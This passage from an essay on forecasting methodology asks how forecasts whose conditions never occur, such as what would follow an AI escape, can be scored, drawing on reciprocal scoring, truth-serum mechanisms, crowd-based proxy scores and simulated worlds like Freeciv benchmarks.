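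Historians already make such predictions without saying so. At least one historian concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States stopped mattering in 1940, as Churchill and Roosevelt became close. Later archival work showed that the debts caused diplomatic tension for decades. Britain still hasn't paid them.

Gill and colleagues suggest several ways to make the practice explicit. Historians could add predictions to the end of an article, or publish them before visiting an archive. They could also find and test implicit predictions in older books. The most ambitious suggestion is a tournament in which only the organisers have seen the documents.

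The treaty forecaster could do something similar. Suppose a smaller AI incident happens in 2026 and the American government discusses it in private. If public alarm leads to binding limits, officials should at least have drafted some. The forecaster gives an 80% chance that the papers from those discussions, once released, will include such a draft. A critic who thinks governments mainly protect their own AI companies gives a 20% chance.

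Suppose the papers come out and contain no draft. The forecaster gave this a 20% chance and the critic gave it 80%. A reader who had thought the two accounts equally likely should now give the forecaster's account a 20% chance, since 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2. If the forecaster's account implies a 70% chance of a treaty after a major incident and the critic's implies 10%, the reader's estimate should fall from 40% to 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 10% = 22%, even though no major incident occurred.

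The forecaster might reply that the 2026 incident was too small to count. Virmajoki notes that this problem is general, because a prediction never follows from one principle alone and its failure can always be blamed on some other assumption. The best protection is for both sides to agree beforehand on what will count as a test, as Gill and colleagues recommend. Even then, the papers may never be released, or the officials may have written nothing down.

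### Can a machine do the reading?

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What if Tomorrow is the World Cup Final?*, developed an automatic measure for scoring conditional forecasts of quantities over time, including forecasts whose conditions never occur. In their title example, a model uses recent traffic data to forecast tomorrow's traffic as if tomorrow were the World Cup final.

Gu and colleagues score a forecast on how well it keeps the lasting features of the earlier data, such as patterns that come from the makeup of a city's population, and on how well it fits the written description of the condition. To compute the two scores, they trained a neural network to match real sequences with their histories and descriptions.

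In each trial, the network got a real sequence and three candidates to match it with, so guessing would be right a third of the time. It chose the right description in 78% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset, and the right history in 55% to 92%. But the wrong candidates were random, so the test shows only that the network can recognize a rough fit, not that it can tell a good forecast from a slightly better one.

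A forecast can also fit the condition well and still be wrong. Gu and colleagues included artificial data for which they knew the right answer even under counterfactual conditions. On these data, a model called VerbalTS ranked second of nine for fit to the condition but had the largest errors. The same happened with real weather data.

Training a model to do well on the measure also risks making its forecasts less accurate. When Gu and colleagues trained their own model this way, both scores rose slightly on traffic data, but so did the average error, from 0.31 to 0.35. On another dataset, the error barely changed. They say that the measure puts plausibility ahead of numerical accuracy.

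Written rationales are harder to score. Karvetski and colleagues' software measures features of the language, and Gemini ranked themes by prominence without judging whether the arguments were sound. Yuan and colleagues trained a model that could use written reasoning to resolve contradictions between forecasts, but they tested it on questions with known outcomes.

Researchers could test a machine reader by planting flaws in good rationales, such as two steps that contradict each other, and counting how many it finds. This would measure how well the reader spots bad logic, but not whether it knows what would follow an AI escape.

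### What isn't on the page

People often settle on a number before they have reasons for it. Karvetski and colleagues point out that later accounts of how someone reached a judgment are a poor guide to what they were thinking, and a rationale written a minute after the number may be no better. A reader who can still question the forecaster can test whether a reason mattered by taking it away. If the treaty forecaster learns that the Chernobyl conventions don't limit reactors and still says 70%, the conventions probably had little effect on the forecast.

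A well-written rationale can also mislead the reader. Liptay and colleagues ran the Opus agent eight times on each of 200 difficult questions. On 75 of them, some runs gave probabilities above 50% and others below, although the agent had the same archive to search each time. A reader could therefore get two articulate rationales from one system for opposite conclusions. People who write the best rationales aren't necessarily the most accurate forecasters. RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* describes a small tournament in which one forecaster had the top accuracy score from May to September and another produced the best rationale in September. Both did well overall, so this is only weak evidence that the two skills differ.

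Reasons that nobody thought of are the hardest to judge. In another of Liptay and colleagues' cases, the question was whether Brazil's lower house would pass a recycling and reuse bill by the end of 2025. The Opus agent gave this a 30% chance, correctly noting that the house had repeatedly scheduled votes on the bill without holding them. But Brazil was about to host COP30, the United Nations climate summit, and the government wanted an achievement to present there. The house passed the bill 12 days before the summit opened.

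None of the agent's 17 searches about the bill mentioned COP30 or the climate, and its rationale didn't mention the summit either. FutureSearch's system had identified the summit and forecast 70%. A second run of the Opus agent also identified it, but still forecast only 35%.

Checking each link in the agent's argument wouldn't have revealed the omission. A reader is more likely to notice an omission if they list the ways the outcome could come about before reading the rationale, but this helps only if they can think of the missing mechanism. In the Brazilian case, reviewers knew where to look because of the vote, but they will never have such a result to help them find a mechanism missing from a forecast whose condition never occurred.

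## Can other forecasters' judgments stand in for the missing outcome?

If an AI never escapes, forecasts of what would follow an escape can't be scored against a real result. Organisers can still ask other skilled forecasters what would have happened, and reciprocal scoring uses their answers in place of the result. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) designed the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* for questions that events can't settle, such as how many lives a policy would have saved if a government had adopted it.

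Organisers recruit forecasters with good track records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate. Everyone answers the same question, and each forecaster earns more the closer their answer is to the other team's median.

Suppose the question is how likely U is if a system escapes. The other team's five members say 1%, 3%, 4%, 8% and 30%, so the median is 4%. Each forecaster's penalty is the squared distance from that median, so one who says 10% gets (0.10 − 0.04)² = 0.0036 and one who says 2% gets (0.02 − 0.04)² = 0.0004. The organisers can pay them the same day, whether or not a system ever escapes.

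Using the median instead of the mean changes who wins here. One member of the other team said 30%, which raises that team's mean to 9.2%, so the forecaster who said 10% would win under a rule that used the mean. Karger and colleagues chose the median so that a few outliers couldn't decide the scores.

Reciprocal scoring also gives forecasters as much reason to be careful about unlikely conditions as about likely ones, because the penalty for missing the other team's median doesn't depend on how likely the condition is.

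### Why would anyone answer honestly?

A forecaster who expects the other team to be careful and accurate should expect its median to be close to the truth, so the forecaster's best guess about the world is also the best guess about the median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it.

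When forecasters are rewarded for agreeing, careless answers can be stable too. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. They win a prize only if they all give the same number. They can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three say zero, none of them gains by doing the modelling alone, so zero is stable. The researchers propose including at least one person who everyone knows will do the modelling. If everyone also believes that careful work leads to the same answer, only 500 million is stable.

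That last belief is hard to defend for AI risk, because the skeptics and concerned participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' project still disagreed widely after eight weeks of study.

People can also learn to cheat. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 schemes for rewarding answers that nobody can check. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, online workers repeatedly reported a signal they had seen and earned money according to how their reports compared with others'. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid better, while workers paid a flat fee were more truthful. In that game, though, cheating was easy and honesty took no effort, unlike in forecasting.

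### Ten questions and thirteen policies

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose outcomes could be checked. They had 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June 2021, including the oil price, Covid cases in India and the temperature in Sydney. About a third competed for prizes based on the real outcomes, and another third for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. The control group knew that its prizes would be decided by a random draw.

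The table gives each group's median error, in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower numbers are better.

| Group | Error of best guesses | Error over the full range of forecasts | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Scored on closeness to the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

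The people scored against the panel did as well on best guesses as those scored on outcomes, but slightly worse when the researchers counted the whole range of values each person thought possible (p = .03). Both groups were more accurate than the control group.

Lehmann points out that this wasn't quite reciprocal scoring. Participants were predicting people they probably thought much better informed than themselves, so they had more reason to aim at the truth than if they had been predicting equals. The panel was also competing on real outcomes, which no panel can do for a branch that never occurs. Participants didn't always come close to the panel's forecasts. The superforecasters' median forecast for the number of earthquakes on 30 June was 180, while the people paid to match them said 133 and those scored on outcomes said 130. Those paid to match the panel may have given their own best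 guesses, which the method is meant to encourage.

Karger and colleagues had used the method on conditional forecasts the year before. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid that year. They then repeated the estimate for each of 13 options (eleven policies and two bundles), supposing the government adopted it immediately and all else stayed equal. These were interventional forecasts, so the forecasters didn't have to treat a mask mandate as a sign that the pandemic had got worse. At most one of these scenarios could occur, but the organisers could score the forecasts for all of them as soon as the two-week exercise ended.

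The two teams ranked the 13 options similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The forecasters expected the most from a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they thought would save over 40,000 lives that year. Later research supports parts of the ranking. They placed a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second from the bottom, and a study of 114 European areas also found limits on large gatherings to be among the least effective measures. But they ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, though most of the real orders were less strict than the one in the question.

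Agreement between the teams is weak evidence that they were right, because both could read the same epidemiological models and news. Their combined forecast for 2020 without any new policy was 280,000 deaths, about 99,000 below the actual number of just under 379,000. That error is more than twice the largest effect they expected from any option. They could still have been right about the differences between policies. But a forecaster who privately expected 379,000 deaths would have lost money by reporting that number.

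Most of the forecasters apparently answered honestly. Of the 19 who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, and estimated that it differed from their actual belief by about 15% on average.

### Answers that are more common than expected

Rewarding people for agreeing with others discourages unusual answers. Drazen Prelec of MIT tried to avoid this with the Bayesian truth serum, which he published in 2004. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer then earns

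log(share of people who gave it / average predicted share),

so it pays well if it is more common than people predicted. The rest of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

Suppose 100 forecasters say whether an AI escape would raise the risk of extinction above 5%, and also predict what share of the group will say yes. Thirty say yes, but the average prediction was 15%. Each "yes" scores log(0.30 / 0.15) = 0.69 and each "no" scores log(0.70 / 0.85) = −0.19, so the minority scores higher.

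People can expect to do best by giving the answer they believe, because they can treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who believes "yes" will expect more people to say yes than someone who believes "no" does, and will therefore expect "yes" to be more common than the average prediction. The same reasoning applies to someone who believes "no".

This argument works only if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and the others answer honestly. Prelec's original version also needs a large group and a fixed list of answers, so it can't take a probability such as 10% directly. Lehmann notes that people in published datasets often start with very different beliefs, as the two sides in the AI debate surely do. A surprisingly common answer can also be wrong. If thirty forecasters had all read the same mistaken article and few others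 had heard of it, the thirty would still score 0.69 each.

Most of the experiments on the truth serum told people that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining the formula. As Lehmann argues, they mainly tested that promise, and it does seem to make people more honest. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people who gave away part of their real earnings donated 44%, while people asked hypothetically said they would donate 77%. Others who heard the promise before answering the hypothetical question said 47%. These hypothetical answers were conditional forecasts of a sort, since the situation never arose. But people can improve forecasts of their own behavior just by being honest with themselves, and honesty won't tell a forecaster what an escaped AI would do.

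### Using the crowd to find skilled forecasters

A judge can compute proxy scores from ordinary forecasts alone. The judge measures how far each person's forecasts are from the crowd's combined forecast, and treats the people closest to it as the most skilled. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, tested this on 515 people from the Good Judgment Project, a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves. Distance from the crowd on one half had a correlation of 0.60 with inaccuracy on the other. Inaccuracy on the first half, which a judge can measure only after the outcomes are known, had a correlation of 0.74 with inaccuracy on the second.

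In a smaller study they describe, with 175 forecasters and 11 questions, the corresponding correlation for proxy scores was 0.44. The scores were slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than strong ones.

Proxy scores assume that the crowd is unbiased. Surrogate scores allow for a crowd that is sometimes wrong and correct for its errors. Suppose a judge treats the crowd's verdict on a yes/no question as if it were the outcome, and knows that such verdicts are wrong 20% of the time. The corrected penalty is

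(0.8 × penalty if the verdict is right − 0.2 × penalty if the verdict is wrong) / 0.6.

A forecaster who gives 90% to something that would have happened should get a Brier penalty of 0.01. If the crowd is wrong 20% of the time, the corrected penalty is −0.257 when the crowd says yes and 1.077 when it says no. The average is 0.8 × (−0.257) + 0.2 × 1.077, or 0.01, so on average the correction gives the same score as the real outcome would have. This works only if the judge has a good estimate of the crowd's error rate and the crowd's mistakes are unrelated to the forecaster's.

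Atanasov and Himmelstein cite results from 14 datasets in which surrogate scores tracked accuracy slightly better than proxy scores. However, the forecasters in the Good Judgment Project were regularly scored on real events, which probably helped keep the crowd's forecasts close to the truth. Nobody has had that kind of feedback on forecasts of what follows an AI escape, and there is no record for estimating how often a crowd gets such forecasts wrong.

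### When the crowd shares a mistake

The main objection to scoring people on agreement is that it can reward an error everyone shares and penalize someone who knows better. Lehmann gives the example of two players who win if they label a picture the same way. One recognizes an Iberian lynx but does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably can't identify the species. Similarly, a forecaster might find evidence that an escape would carry a 12% risk of extinction, but expect the other team to miss that evidence and say 4%. Under reciprocal scoring, the forecaster would then expect to score better by saying 4% too.

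Karger and colleagues reply that a large team is unlikely to miss useful evidence. If each of its 50 members has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that nobody does is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But a person who finds the evidence won't move the median much without convincing a large part of the team, which seems difficult with AI risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much.

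Karger and colleagues also reply that organisers can choose a reference group with an excellent record, so that predicting the group's forecasts is nearly the same as predicting the truth. The tournament partly tests this.

### What the tournament's first 38 answers show

The tournament used a modified form of reciprocal scoring to score its 169 participants on questions about the years after 2030. As Hadshar explains in a post written with the institute, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what other superforecasters and experts would say. Someone with an unusual view could therefore report it and still get a good score. But the score no longer directly rewards people for taking care over their own forecasts.

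Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave extinction from AI by 2100 a median chance of 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. For extinction from any cause, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports 1.1% for the best fifth of experts and 32% for the worst fifth, and suggests that the best predictors plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best.

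People may also score well at predicting others' forecasts for a less flattering reason: they assume others share their view, and their view happens to be typical. Karger and colleagues (2025) found that the people most worried about AI expected others' long-range forecasts to be higher than they were. This shows that they misjudged other people, but it doesn't show that they misjudged AI. Superforecasters also scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

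By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate, so using superforecasters as the reference group would have had no clear advantage over using experts. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which supports using a median as a stand-in for the truth. But the median was no more accurate than an algorithm that simply extended current trends.

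The superforecasters did worst on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three tests for language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

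If organisers had scored the Olympiad question by closeness to the superforecasters' 2.3%, a forecaster who said 30% would have had a penalty of (0.30 − 0.023)² = 0.077, and one who copied the superforecasters would have had none. Scored against the real outcome, the first forecaster's penalty is 0.49 and the copier's is 0.95. The peer score would have favoured the less accurate forecaster, and on all four questions it would have rewarded forecasters for agreeing with a group that underestimated AI progress. A skilled reference group may remove individual mistakes, but this group's members shared a mistake about the subject of an AI-risk tree.

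The institute's summary doesn't report whether the people who were best at predicting others were also more accurate on the 38 questions, but it does report that accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. If skill at predicting others were very strongly correlated with accuracy, and strongly correlated with low estimates of risk, the more accurate forecasters should have given lower estimates. They didn't, which is a reason for caution but not proof, because skill at predicting others could have a correlation of 0.7 with both accuracy and low estimates even if those two were uncorrelated with each other. Hadshar mentions evidence that reciprocal scores are correlated with short-range accuracy, but says it is unclear whether this extends to long-range forecasts.

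The tournament also didn't include conditional questions about extinction from AI. The organisers asked some in a survey afterwards, where the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AGI arrives by 2070. Even a full analysis of the resolved questions would therefore test peer scores only on ordinary forecasts.

### Scoring the reasons as well

Peer scores depend only on the number a forecaster gives. A forecaster who says 2% if there is an escape scores better than one who says 10%, whether the 2% came from a careful study of safeguards or from knowing that superforecasters usually give low numbers. Predicting other forecasters well may require understanding their reasons, but it doesn't show whose reasons are better.

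Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose applying reciprocal scoring to explanations too. One team would predict how insightful another team will find an argument, and would learn its score within days. They call such measures a "silver standard", to be trusted only where they reduce noise or bias or help to predict real outcomes. They would also pair each long-range question with a prediction of what other forecasters will say about it, so that organisers can compare the two kinds of score once the question resolves.

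When a condition never occurs, there is no outcome against which to check the forecasts that depend on it. Organisers could check whether a team's favourite explanations led to accurate forecasts on other questions, but on the unrealised branch they would be rewarding whatever arguments the team finds convincing, including those that appeal to its biases. If neither team has thought of the most likely way for an escaped AI to cause a disaster, both can settle on a 4% probability and everyone will still score well.

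## What do simulated worlds show, where every branch can be played out?

Both teams in a reciprocal-scoring exercise can settle on 4% without anyone noticing that they have missed the most likely route to disaster. Researchers can check for such mistakes in a simulated world. They save the world at some moment, change one thing, run the simulation and score the forecast against what happens. Then they load the same save and run it without the change. Both branches produce an outcome, so the judge can score forecasts about either one, whereas in real history only one branch happens.

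Researchers can also run each branch hundreds of times. Suppose an empire becomes the leading power in 120 of 200 runs when a river flows past its capital, and in 80 of 200 when the river has dried up, so its chances are about 60% with the river and 40% without it. A forecaster who said 75% and 55% was about 15 points too high on both branches but right that the river makes a difference of about 20 points. Real history would have produced only one outcome on one branch, which couldn't have shown either the forecaster's error or the size of the river's effect.

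Because the researchers impose the change, this kind of test scores interventional forecasts.

### Rerunning history for intelligence analysts

The largest attempt to test people this way was FOCUS, a programme run by IARPA, the intelligence research agency. Analysts who review a failure often conclude that they would have avoided it if they had, for example, double-checked their assumptions. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, such claims are very often the basis for lessons about the future, but hardly anyone had measured their accuracy. Nobody can re-run real history, so IARPA had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations.

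Philip Tetlock worked on one of the competing teams. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, *Philip Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything* (2019), he compared ordinary arguments about history to a medical trial where the doctors make up the data for the control group. Conservatives are sure the Cold War would have continued without Ronald Reagan, while liberals are sure it would have ended anyway.

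One of the simulations was Civilization V, a strategy game about building empires, with the computer playing every side. Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes one problem in which the forecasters received a 57-page report on a game where the Inca had become by far the strongest power by turn 500. They then had to say what would have happened if the river around the Inca capital had dried up at the start.

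IARPA let the team run 50 games to see how things usually went, but didn't let them try out the change, use machine learning or read the game's code. They could look for correlations but couldn't experiment, which put them in roughly the position of a real analyst.

Ezra Karger, who later helped design reciprocal scoring, began with the 50 games. Each had six civilizations, so he had 300 examples from which to judge how large a population tends to be at a given turn. His teammate Elaine Rich, a retired pharmacist, condensed the report to about 200 words. They waited until then to ask how much the river mattered. They considered, for instance, whether a weaker Inca empire might have done better early on because its rivals would have attacked someone else.

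The forecasters knew how the actual game had gone, so they were in the position of someone judging a branch after its condition has failed. Someone making a conditional forecast in advance knows less.

In the first round, 30 superforecasters answered 100 questions across four simulations. As a team, they scored 0.6 standard deviations better than the control group, students of intelligence analysis at Mercyhurst University. A team from the company Raytheon BBN, which recruited members of the public and gave them a structured procedure, scored 0.37 standard deviations better. A third team, from Charles River Analytics, did about as well as the students.

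The hardest simulation was of an epidemic called PurplePox. Forecasters saw data from one county on an imaginary island and had to predict what would have happened across the whole island if schools had closed early. The superforecasters were again the most accurate team. Epidemiologists who had volunteered to advise them also made predictions, which the psychologist Barbara Mellers described to Quartz as "way off". The article doesn't include scores for those predictions.

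These results give some support to judging forecasts about unrealised branches by the forecaster's record. The superforecasters were chosen for their success at predicting real political events, and they also did well on what-if questions about unfamiliar worlds. But the teams also differed in their methods and their experience of working together, so the round doesn't show how much of the advantage the forecasters' records explain.

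Tetlock told Wiblin in an interview that some people who knew a lot about Civilization V made poor forecasts, while others who knew little did reasonably well with simple statistical rules. He thought even very skilled players have blind spots that a clever question writer can exploit, but said his team didn't yet know exactly what was going wrong.

McDermott, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Developing an Adaptive Framework to Support Intelligence Analysis*, describe the Charles River team's method, a five-stage process that makes analysts work out several possible paths before settling on a forecast. They adapted it for five sets of counterfactual problems and say it helps improve forecasts. The first-round result doesn't support that, although the process may have improved afterwards.

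### Whose forecasts should count for more?

Raytheon BBN's team used its data to study which members of a small group should get the most weight. *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, a conference poster by Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, describes people working in teams of three. Each person had one hour of training on one of five simulations and three hours on a reasoning process called IMPACT. The teams then did twelve hours of analysis over six days and answered 18 questions, six about each of three counterfactual scenarios.

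IMPACT has three steps. Participants first study the background material, including what happened in the original runs. They then build a causal model with at least five factors, note the direction and size of each factor's effect, and assign probabilities to several ranges of possible answers. Finally, they discuss their disagreements as a team and revise their forecasts.

The simplest way to produce a team forecast is to average the three members' final forecasts with equal weights. Widmer and colleagues compared this method with ten alternatives. In the table, a negative number means the alternative was more accurate than equal weights.

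| What the team answer took into account | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Each person's first forecast as well as the final one | −0.0066 |
| How closely people followed the process | −0.0052 |
| How much they engaged in discussion | −0.0047 |
| Words that suggest weighing conflicting views | −0.0041 |
| Tests of numeracy and of resisting tempting wrong answers | −0.0023 |
| Confidence in themselves | −0.0009 |
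| Performance in training | −0.0007 |
| Own and teammates' confidence together | +0.0007 |
| Accuracy on factual outcomes | +0.0019 |
| Teammates' confidence in them | +0.0034 |

It seems that a judge should assess how people reason and ignore how accurate they were about what actually happened. If that were true, it would be a reason not to score only the branches that occur.

The differences are far too small to show this. The poster doesn't name its scoring rule, but it may well be a form of the Brier score, since the forecasts are probabilities and lower scores are better. If it is the form that counts only the event itself, a gain of 0.0052 is like raising a forecast from 50% to 50.5% for something that happens, and a loss of 0.0019 is like lowering it from 50% to 49.8%.

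The poster also gives no significance tests or margins of error. With ten alternatives to equal weights, a few would probably look better by luck alone. The six questions about each scenario all concern the same change to the same world, so a team that misunderstood the change could get all six wrong.

"Accuracy on factual outcomes" may not measure forecasting skill, either. Participants looked up the original outcomes in the first step, so the measure might mostly reflect how carefully they read. The score for conflicting views is consistent with what Karvetski and colleagues found in the rationales of accurate tournament forecasters, but at −0.0041 it adds very little to that evidence.

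### Two changes to a game of Freeciv

Language models can answer thousands of questions about simulated worlds, which allows larger tests. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, an open-source game modelled on the Civilization series. A model reads a report on a game at turn 60 and answers questions about turns 90 to 270, such as whether a civilization with 19 cities at turn 60 will have more than 25 at turn 240.

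Lee and colleagues distinguish unconditional, observational and interventional forecasts. They score interventional forecasts by editing the saved game. Researchers could score observational ones by collecting many games and looking at those where the condition came about by itself. Observational and interventional forecasts can differ, as in the pause example, because a civilization that becomes a republic on its own may already be ahead of its neighbours.

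The main set has 4,655 yes/no questions and 2,310 questions about quantities, all unconditional. Lee and colleagues haven't yet released any observational questions. They tried switching a civilization's government to a republic and, as a separate intervention, adding 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models in the comparison had a positive "intervention gain" on both, ranging from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

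Lee and colleagues calculate the gain by taking a model's forecasts from before and after it was told about the change and comparing both with what happened in the changed world. A positive gain means that the second forecast was closer, which can happen even if the model misjudged the effect of the change.

Suppose an event has a 60% chance with or without the extra gold. A model forecasts 40% at first and 50% once it is told about the gold. Its expected Brier penalty falls from 0.28 to 0.25, although the revision wrongly treats the gold as making a difference. The penalty falls because the first forecast was too low and the revision happened to raise it. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare the change in the forecast with the difference in the event's probability between the two worlds.

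The placebo test is also hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues gave another model, Claude Opus 4.5, a condition that changed nothing, to see whether the word "if" alone would alter its forecasts. Its Brier score barely changed, from 0.169 to 0.165. With the real condition about the republic, the score rose to 0.360, which is worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always answering 50%.

The paper concludes that Opus 4.5 was responding to the content of the condition and not just to its wording. That seems right, but it responded badly, which is hard to reconcile with the gains for all nine other models on the same intervention. It's also possible that the 0.169 comes from the unchanged world, where the questions may have been easier. If both are true, comparing it with 0.360 doesn't show much about whether the condition helped.

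Lee and colleagues describe the interventions as demonstrations, too small to serve as a proper benchmark. They add that Freeciv is a simplified world with fixed rules and rule-based opponents, so skill at forecasting it may not carry over to worlds with adaptive, human-like adversaries. In their even smaller test on people, ten participants answered 24 questions, and their average forecast did slightly worse than spreading probability evenly over the possible answers.

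### How large is the effect?

A second Freeciv project makes the missing comparison. From each saved game, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, run an unedited version, a repeat of it, a version with a real edit and one with a placebo edit that should hardly matter. There are eleven kinds of real edit, including changes to a civilization's treasury, its cities and its attitude to its neighbours. Models forecast quantities such as population with and without the edit, and the difference between the two forecasts is the predicted effect. The score for a set of predictions, which Li and colleagues call capture, is

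1 − (total error in the predicted effects) / (total size of the real effects).

If an edit raises a civilization's score by 10 points and a model predicts 8, capture is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. A model that predicts no effect gets 0, and one that predicts 25 points gets 1 − 15/10 = −0.5.

On the main set of worlds, all eleven models scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by predicting that the edits had no effect. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08, and nine scored below −0.3. Most predicted the direction of an effect better than chance but often greatly exaggerated its size. They also changed their forecasts about as much for placebo edits as for real ones.

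Some of the error was unavoidable, because reloading a saved game can change its random events. Li and colleagues estimate that even someone who knew the game's complete current state and rules would score only 0.39. But this randomness can't explain the negative scores, since anybody can get 0 by predicting no effect.

Li and colleagues conclude that a good record on ordinary forecasts doesn't reliably predict skill on the edited branch. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was slightly better than a model called Inkling at ordinary forecasts of quantities but much worse at predicting effects, scoring −0.60 against −0.31. Still, across the eleven models, their published scores for the two skills have a correlation of about 0.7. Eleven models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, and stronger models may simply be better at both. The scores suggest that a record on realised branches gives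 a judge some idea of which forecaster to prefer, but not of whether that forecaster is any good. GLM-5.3 was the best at ordinary forecasts of quantities, yet at predicting effects it still did worse than a forecast of no effect.

Knowing the rules made a large difference. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol tools and a manual containing the game's rules and patterns from 447 other worlds. Its capture rose from −0.60 to 0.13, and it largely stopped reacting to placebos.

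They also used the simulation to check reasoning. In one experiment, five models had to predict intermediate states of the world before giving a final answer, and the researchers compared both with the game's records. In 4.7% to 9.5% of cases, the final answer beat a simple reference forecast but the intermediate predictions didn't, so the reasoning behind those answers was no better than extrapolation. A reader can't check a rationale about an AI escape this way, because neither the escape nor the steps leading to it happened.

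### Simulating real countries

Lustick and Tetlock (2021) argue in *The simulation manifesto* that researchers should simulate the real world, not just games. They think neither deep knowledge of one country nor statistics about many can anticipate rare disasters such as sneak attacks and pandemics. To prepare for these, governments need well-calibrated conditional forecasts of what their policies would do, and Lustick and Tetlock think simulations built on theories of cause and effect are the best way to get them.

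One simulation modeled Bangladesh before an election and supported American policymaking in the summer of 2013. The University of Pennsylvania's *Replication Materials for "The simulation manifesto"* explains that such work aims to treat the history that occurs as one sample from many possible histories. The same page lists a model of Syria that estimates how the likelihood of civilian casualties between 2011 and 2014 would have changed if, for example, the United States had retaliated against the Assad government in 2013 or Iran had stayed out of the war.

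These models assign a result to branches that never happened. Freeciv's code determines everything that happens in the game, but the Syria model's code is only its builders' theory of Syria, so a forecaster who disagrees with its output may be right. The model can be checked against events that did occur, but its accuracy there may not carry over to the other branches.

*Reaction*, a published commentary, broadly supports the proposal but points out that researchers already do this and call it exploratory modelling. They run many models with different assumptions, since a collection can capture more of the available theories and educated guesses than any single model.

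Simulations could help in a dispute about whether an AI escape would lead to disaster. The forecaster who says 10% and the one who says 2% could each write down how fast an escaped system would spread, how soon governments would notice and what they would do. A programmer could turn each account into a simulation. If the second forecaster's own assumptions led to disaster in 9% of runs, that forecaster would need to explain why their forecast was so much lower. The simulations would not show whose assumptions were true.

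### From games to AI risk

A forecaster could do very well in Freeciv by using base rates that have no equivalent in an AI-risk tree. Forecasters can learn how a game works by watching it many times. Karger had 300 examples to start from, and GPT-5.6 Sol's manual drew on 447 worlds that all ran on the same software. But there are no earlier escapes by advanced AI systems to count, and a system that escaped might behave in ways nobody had seen before.

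A simulation can test forecasters and their methods, even though it can't test a claim such as that an escape carries a 10% risk of extinction. It can show whether a forecaster exaggerates the effects of every change, reacts to irrelevant details, or predicts the right result through the wrong steps. People who make these mistakes when the answer is available may well make them when it isn't.

Some evidence suggests that forecasting faults found in simulated worlds carry over to real ones. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found a fault in the strategy game Freeciv and then looked for it in real data. The correlation between a model's capability and its accuracy was 0.67 for forecasts 30 turns ahead, but −0.42 for forecasts 210 turns ahead. When growth was accelerating, the more capable models set the top of their forecast range too high, and they did badly when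 a war or some other shock ended the growth.

The same reversal appeared in records of 1,339 pre-vaccine measles seasons in the United States. The correlation was 0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and −0.41 for forecasts twenty weeks ahead. More capable models also did worse on Covid cases, house prices before the 2008 crash and hyperinflation, but not on influenza, which rises less explosively.

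Telling the models what the numbers represented removed the problem for Covid but not for hyperinflation. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the 1980s, its rationale mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them. A reader looking only for signs of open-mindedness would have counted that as one, but the model still followed the trend, and its central forecast was about seven million times too high.

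This is useful for AI-risk trees, where many branches involve rapid growth that a government, a shortage or an accident might interrupt. But it is evidence only about ordinary forecasts, because nobody in these tests had to suppose a condition that later failed.

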